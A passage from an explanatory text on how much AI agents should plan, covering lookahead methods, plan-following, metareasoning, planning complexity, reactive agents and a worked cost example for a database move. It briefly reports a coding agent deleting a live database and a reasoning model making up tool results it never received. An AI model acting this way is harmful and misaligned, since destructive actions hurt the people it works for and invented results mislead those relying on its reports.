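Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. For any two actions that the agent scores differently, there is a possible world where the higher-scoring action leads to nothing and the other leads to a reward of $M$. The agent gets 0 in that world, however large $M$ is. *Beam search*, which keeps the best few partial routes instead of one, doesn't solve the problem, because it can drop the right route if enough wrong ones score higher. An agent that looks one step further finds the reward if it comes at the next step.

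The proof applies only if the score ignores what comes later. If a model scores "director" higher because that step is likely to lead to a birthplace, it is looking ahead, even if it writes down only one step. Experiments are needed to show how often real agents make this mistake.

Wang and colleagues compared four strategies, including their own method, FLARE. FLARE has a language model propose a few actions, simulates routes three steps long, and has a model compare them. It uses the results to rate the first step of each route, takes only the best first step, and plans again. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of questions, CWQ and WebQSP. It also shows how often agents chose a tempting but wrong first step, and how often they recovered after their first error.

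| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | Wrong first step | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Looking ahead made up for using a smaller model in one of the two agent frameworks tested. There, a small Llama model with FLARE scored 73.9% on CWQ, while GPT-4o, working one step at a time, scored 68.6%. In the other framework, the two models scored about the same.

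In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a ReAct agent completed 61.3% of tasks. It completed 73.5% with a tree search that committed to a whole plan, and 77.8% with FLARE, which replans after every action. An agent trained by reinforcement learning completed 77.4% with only partial lookahead, so training can work about as well as explicit planning. FLARE needs a way to simulate each action, which is much easier in a network of facts than on a live website.

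### Whether agents follow their plans

A good plan is of little use if the agent doesn't follow it, and agents often don't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents write a plan and then gave it to an ordinary ReAct loop to carry out. The agents carried out all the steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They did so less often when plans were longer. On a test of software repairs, the model Qwen3.6 followed 22.3% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5.9% of those with eight to ten.

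An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan, for example when it sees that a step is no longer necessary. But Oota and colleagues also found that programs that controlled how the agent carried out its plan raised success from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. The method that worked best in ALFWorld carries out several candidate plans separately and keeps the most promising result, so part of that gain may come from extra attempts, which an agent wouldn't have if its first attempt did permanent damage.

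### How newer models compare

The four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested are old by the standards of late 2026 and don't reason at length before answering. The team chose them because most of the prompts and agent designs in the test were made for such models. Their success rates therefore don't carry over to current models. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 22.4%, 33.7% and 0.0% in three planning domains, and Claude 4.6 scored 56.1%, 97.9% and 60.5%. The proof that an agent can copy an offline planner doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't show whether stronger agents do so.

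*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested much stronger models on offline planning, in which a model must write a complete solution to a sliding-tile puzzle without tools or feedback. In the main test, each model tried 320 puzzles three times each. The shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 40 moves. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 83.5% of its attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56.0%.

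The strongest models still wasted moves, although the instructions asked for a shortest solution. GPT-6 Astra found a shortest solution only 26.7% of the time. On a harder set, where the shortest solutions averaged 55 moves, its solutions averaged about 126. An agent limited to twice the minimum number of moves would often run out before finishing such a plan. The puzzles were also favourable to the models, because Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution that never moves a tile away from its final place. A model therefore never had to take a step that looked bad at first.

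### Which conditions the tests include

The table shows how far five of these tests impose the four conditions under which planning should help.

| Test | Limited resources | Irreversible steps | Real-world time | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | Call limit, rarely reached | An impossible action ends the run | No | No penalty |
| Göbel and colleagues | Tokens counted, not limited | No, the agent can start again | 180-second limit, but the blocks wait | No |
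| Huang and colleagues | Calls counted, attempts limited | No, a rejected move changes nothing | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues (questions) | Tokens counted | No, but agents rarely recovered | No | No |
| Cheng and Ling | Moves counted, not limited | An illegal move spoils the plan | No | No |

None of the five lets the world change while the model is thinking, so slow planning is a disadvantage only where thinking time is limited. None penalises side effects either. In the hospital tasks, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed, but the score depends only on whether the plan reaches the goal and how many actions it takes. The dirty bed matters only if the goal or a later step needs a clean one.

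The tests with fatal mistakes also cover only one kind of irreversible step, which is attempting an action that the rules make impossible. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with a command that worked, so a program that blocks only impossible actions would not have stopped it.

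## How much planning is enough?

Ideally, an agent stops planning and acts once more planning is unlikely to improve its choice enough to justify the extra time and computation. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of *metareasoning* (reasoning about how to reason) on this idea. They treat each step of thinking, such as examining one more route, as an action the agent can choose to take or skip.

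### The value of one more computation

The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action from further thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition for an agent with beliefs $b$ that is considering a computation $c$. In symbols, it amounts to

$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(a_{\text{after}})\big] - V(a_{\text{now}}) - \text{cost}$$

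Here $a_{\text{now}}$ is the action the agent would choose with its present beliefs, and $a_{\text{after}}$ is the one it would choose after doing $c$ and any further computations that then seem worthwhile. The cost term covers all of these computations. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two jobs. Job A is worth 10 units for certain. Job B has a 25% chance of being worth 14 and a 75% chance of being worth 6, so it is worth 8 on average, and a robot that doesn't think further takes A. If it first calculates B's exact value, it switches to B 25% of the time and gains 4 units when it does. Otherwise it still takes A and gains nothing. The calculation is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit on average, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. If B could never be worth more than 9, the calculation would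 have no value, however unsure the robot was about B.

Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses the same reasoning in a game-playing program. If $\alpha$ is the value of the move that currently looks best, the expected benefit of examining another move is

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} p(x)\,(x - \alpha)\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the other move's estimated value after the computation. The integral starts at $\alpha$ because a result below that doesn't change the choice.

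Errors in the robot's model reduce this benefit. Suppose its calculation of job B is wrong one time in five. The robot then switches to a better job in 20% of cases, gaining 4 units, and to a worse job in 15% of cases, losing 4. The calculation therefore gains it only 0.2 units on average. If the calculation is wrong one time in four, the average gain is zero, and if it is wrong more often than that, a robot that trusts it does worse than one that doesn't think. Thinking for longer with the same faulty model doesn't help.

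### Thinking about how much to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. An agent that compared every possible sequence of computations before starting one might never get to the original problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a good reasoner is likely to do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, since it would reach the same answer after more computation. Some metareasoning can still be better than either extreme.

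A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one allowed. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, point out that this tends to stop an agent too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Suppose option A is worth 10, option B seems to be worth 8, and the agent can make two checks that each cost 0.1. Each check raises or lowers the estimate for B by 1.5, with equal probability. One check can raise B only to 9.5, which is still below A, so the shortcut gives it no value and the agent stops. But two good results would raise B to 11. An agent that makes the first check, and the second only if the first goes well, gains

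$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

units on average. The shortcut errs in only one direction. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends another computation, the best policy would also continue.

They also prove a limit on how much computation is worthwhile. If each computation lowers the agent's utility by the same amount, an agent with the best policy makes, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that amount. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.25 units and each check lowers utility by 0.1, so the limit is an average of 2.5 checks.

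A single decision can take much longer than the average. Suppose one option works half the time, and another works either one third or two thirds of the time. The agent simulates the second option to find out which. After equal numbers of successes and failures, it is as unsure as it was at the start, so another simulation is worth as much as the first was. With bad luck, even the best policy can therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

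Rough estimates of the value of further computation can work well. Russell's program always does the computation with the highest estimated net value and makes a move when none is positive. At the board game Othello, it won six of eight games against a standard program that looked six moves ahead, while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the time the program spent estimating which ones to examine.

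### How hard can planning get?

One argument against heavy planning is that the computation can become unmanageable. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when the actions are quite simple. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows this for a basic form of classical planning in which each action requires certain facts to be true or false and then changes certain facts.

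| Restriction on the actions | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| At most two required facts, all true, and at most two changes | PSPACE-complete |
| Actions can make facts true but never false | NP-complete |
| All required facts are true, and each action changes one fact | Polynomial time |
| Actions require nothing | Polynomial time |

The third row covers a slightly modified version of block stacking, which is easy to solve by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is harder. It is NP-complete even when actions have no preconditions, as long as an action can change two facts. The complexity of some cases is still unknown more than 30 years later. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies planning with actions that have one precondition and one effect.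 This problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, but nobody knows whether it is harder.

Planning is difficult partly because some plans are extremely long. An agent that can advance a 30-digit binary counter only one step at a time needs about a billion steps to get from all zeros to all ones, whether or not it plans. Bylander notes that his results don't depend on the kind of planner, and explicitly includes reactive ones. The results concern the problem itself, so any agent that could always reach the goal when it was reachable would face the same difficulty.

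These results also describe the worst case. Bylander accepts that methods that solve most, but not all, problems quickly are reasonable where partial or approximate solutions will do. The Perseverance rover's planner makes a similar trade-off, producing a schedule that may not be the best.

### Acting without a detailed plan

Other critics argued that competent action usually needs no detailed plan, even where one could be computed. Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s, advised designers to let a robot use the world as its own model. The robot keeps sensing its surroundings and reacts to them, instead of storing a map and making predictions from it. His robots ran layers of simple behaviours at the same time, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. Crouch describes an agent built on similar principles in the thesis *A Situated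 Planning Agent for the Virtual World Environment*, and lists explicit symbolic representations and central control among the things such agents do without.

Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi (1987), a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at the bees that chase it. Pengi chooses each move based on whatever matters at that moment, such as the bee chasing it or the block it is about to kick, without working out a sequence of moves.

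Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, watched people struggle with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system assumed that users were following a particular plan, and its instructions stopped making sense when they did something else. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she describes plans as a resource that people use, not a program that controls them. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids from the bank but has to rely on skill once in the water. The plan is useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

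Supporters of planning had two main replies. In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg argued that storing a response to every situation in advance takes far too much space. A complete table for the 300 yes-or-no facts mentioned earlier would need about $10^{90}$ entries. A few rules can replace the table if they cover nearly every case, which is possible for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for moving a database. In 1991, David Kirsh argued that reacting to the surroundings is not enough when a task depends on things the agent can't currently perceive. For example, a robot can't sense that its battery will be empty in two hours.

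The critics were right that a plan shouldn't fix every movement, and planning researchers came to accept much of this. Ghallab and colleagues' traveller to Canberra, who books the flights and leaves lunch open, uses a plan much as Suchman describes. In most of the critics' examples, mistakes matter little. Pengi can start a new game, a robot that turns the wrong way in an office can turn back, and a failed photocopy wastes a sheet of paper. Mistakes matter more in the rapids, and the canoeist plans before entering them.

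### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent with a good plan still has to decide how long to stick to it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, explain that committing to a plan saves thinking, because the agent can ignore any option that conflicts with it. But the world may change, so the agent also has to reconsider its plan now and then.

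*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation built to study this balance, a grid that changes unpredictably while a robot thinks and moves. Researchers can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for a robot to manage its thinking would depend largely on the environment.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan in 1991, using a simplified Tileworld in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, while cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner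 that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

Suppose a hole is 12 steps away, and taking a step and making a plan each take one unit of time. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 1 + 12 = 13 units. The cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 24. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole disappears after 4 units, the cautious agent notices within 2 units, while the bold agent keeps walking towards an empty square for another 9.

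An agent can get most of both advantages by reconsidering only when something relevant happens. Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when they also reconsidered after certain events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. In the example, such an agent takes 13 units if the hole stays and turns away almost at once if it disappears. This works only if watching for the event takes much less effort than making a new plan.

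### Teaching a language model when to plan

The cautious agent in the Tileworld loses time by reconsidering, but its new plans are no worse than its old ones. A language model's plans can vary from one attempt to the next, so frequent replanning can make its behaviour erratic even when the world waits. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, include this effect in their account of when an agent should make a new plan. It should do so when the expected improvement over keeping the old plan is greater than

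$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

Planning uses computation, delays the agent's next action, and can do harm if it makes the agent change course too often. In the tests, the game pauses while the model thinks, so the delay does no harm.

A plan also becomes less useful as time passes. Paglieri and colleagues call this *plan drift* and expect it to happen faster when the plan is detailed, the model is inaccurate or the surroundings change quickly. For example, a plan to walk four squares north may be out of date as soon as a monster appears, but a plan to find food before dark can stay useful for a long time.

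They tested agents in Crafter, a simple survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures. First, they told Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model), never to plan, to plan at fixed intervals or to plan before every step. Each version played 100 games. They then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide for itself when to plan. The table gives the average score out of 1 and the average number of tokens generated.

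| Agent | Parameters | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never plans | 70 billion | 0.343 | 560 |
| Plans every four steps | 70 billion | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Plans before every step | 70 billion | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Trained, never plans | 8 billion | 0.298 | 878 |
| Trained, decides when to plan | 8 billion | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without training, planning before every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning, for almost the same score. Planning every four steps scored higher than both, but it beat never planning by only 0.036 and used about 20 times as many tokens. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on the price of the tokens and the value of a better score.

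In a second test, agents had to find a target in a network they could see only part of. The agent that planned before every step backtracked the most and succeeded less often than agents that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that a plan makes an agent more consistent, but that constant replanning makes it change course repeatedly.

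A model told to plan "only when necessary" usually planned at every step or not at all. The small model therefore trained in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 recorded games in which the large model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then practised by reinforcement learning. The first stage was necessary because, with reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could choose to plan scored 0.210, compared with 0.274 for one that never planned.

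Training also avoids the problem that deciding how much to think takes thought. The agent has learned from many earlier games when planning tends to help, so it doesn't calculate the value of a plan during the game. This still takes computation, but the computation happens earlier, during training. Most of the training runs took one to two days on eight powerful graphics processors.

With training, agents may need fewer written plans. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the tokens spent on planning, the agents wrote fewer and shorter plans and scored about as well. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned to plan as part of choosing their actions, without writing the plan out.

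The best amount of planning differed between models and tasks. In the network test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned only about once at the start, and did worse the more it planned, perhaps because the task was easy for it. In Crafter, it did much worse when it had to plan before every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with similar markers from its training. A drop in performance attributed to "overplanning" can therefore be partly due to formatting errors.

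### Agents that overthink

An agent *overthinks* when it keeps computing after the value of further computation has fallen below zero. This has become a practical concern with *reasoning models*, which generate a long chain of thought before they answer. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) compared five such models with three ordinary ones on nine kinds of task. The table shows the percentage of correct results for four of the models on three of the kinds of task.

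| Model | Writing a plan | Calling a tool correctly | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 82.9 | 94.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 90.9 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 93.6 | 16.2 | 83.6 |

The two reasoning models were much better at writing plans but had no advantage in the household tasks. DeepSeek-R1 also took about 13 times as long as GPT-4o, averaged over all the tasks.

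Zhou and colleagues trace its score of 16.2% on calling tools to the model's tendency to make up a tool's result when it had no real one. Long reasoning alone doesn't explain the failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reasoned at length and scored 86.5%. But planning can encourage an agent to make up results, because an agent that predicts a result has to remember that it hasn't yet observed it.

In another part of the study, agents could try again after writing a critique of their previous attempt. The stronger reasoning models usually came close to their best result after one or two critiques, while ordinary models often needed four or five.

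Newer agents show similar diminishing returns. In computer-use tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, extra reasoning effort stopped helping Gemini 3.8 Flash at a lower setting on easy tasks than on hard ones. Any fixed setting is therefore likely to be wrong for some tasks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies Russell and Wefald's view to reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results. These all take time and are useful only if they improve what the agent does next.

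### Planning the database move

The agent that has to move a customer database and delete the old copy can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that acting directly carries a 10% chance of losing data worth 50,000 units. Planning the move costs 100 units and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected loss falls from 5,000 to 500, so the net gain is

$$(0.10 - 0.01) \times 50{,}000 - 100 = 4{,}400$$

The estimate doesn't have to be accurate. Planning would still pay for itself if it prevented only one in 50 of the losses.

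Now suppose the agent can make a backup for 20 units, which reduces the loss from a mistake to 300 units, the amount needed to restore the data.

| What the agent does | Cost in advance | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Plans | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Makes a backup | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Makes a backup and plans | 120 | 3 | 123 |

With the backup in place, planning still makes a mistake ten times less likely, but it now saves only 27 units and costs 100.

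Making the backup takes some foresight, because somebody has to recognise beforehand that the deletion could destroy data the company still needs. This may be the agent, or an engineer who set up automatic backups years earlier. So the third row of the table shows a small amount of planning for the one step that could do serious damage, and this is a better use of money than a detailed plan for the whole move.

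This conclusion assumes that the backup can be restored. If it might not be, a loss of 50,000 units is possible again, and the detailed plan is worth its 100 units once the chance of a failed restore exceeds about 1.6%. Testing the backup may use fewer units than the detailed plan.

A time limit changes the choice again. Suppose the company takes its website offline for the move and loses 2,000 units if it isn't back within six hours. Copying the data takes four hours, the backup one and the detailed plan two. The agent can finish on time if it makes either the backup or the plan, but doing both takes seven hours and raises the total cost from 123 units to 2,123. The agent could avoid the delay by planning the day before, while the site is still running, though some of what it learns may be out of date by the time the move starts.

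Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the other team's reports use the old copy, and that a morning without reports costs 1,500 units. The backup doesn't prevent this, because the reports would fail before anybody restored the data. The detailed plan doesn't help either if it considers only data loss. The expected cost of the backup option therefore rises from 50 units to 350.

Reading the old server's access logs would take half an hour and use 10 units, and it would show whether the reports depend on that server. With the backup and the copying, the total is five and a half hours. If the reports do depend on the old server, pointing them to the new one takes another hour and the website would be late, so protecting the other team seems to conflict with the time limit.

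The agent can resolve this by changing the order of the steps. Only the copying has to happen while the website is offline, and the deletion can wait. The agent can bring the site back on the new server, leave the old copy running for another week at a cost of 30 units, and redirect the reports during that week. If the logs always reveal the dependency and redirecting the reports costs almost nothing, the expected total is

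$$50 + 10 + 0.2 \times 30 = 66$$

units instead of 350. The agent spends a little more on storage to protect the reports without missing the deadline, and the deletion stays reversible for longer because it hasn't happened yet.

However, delay and backups can also have unwanted effects. Each extra copy of the database contains customers' personal details, which somebody has to protect and eventually delete. Keeping the copies longer makes a mistake easier to undo but gives an intruder more time to find them.
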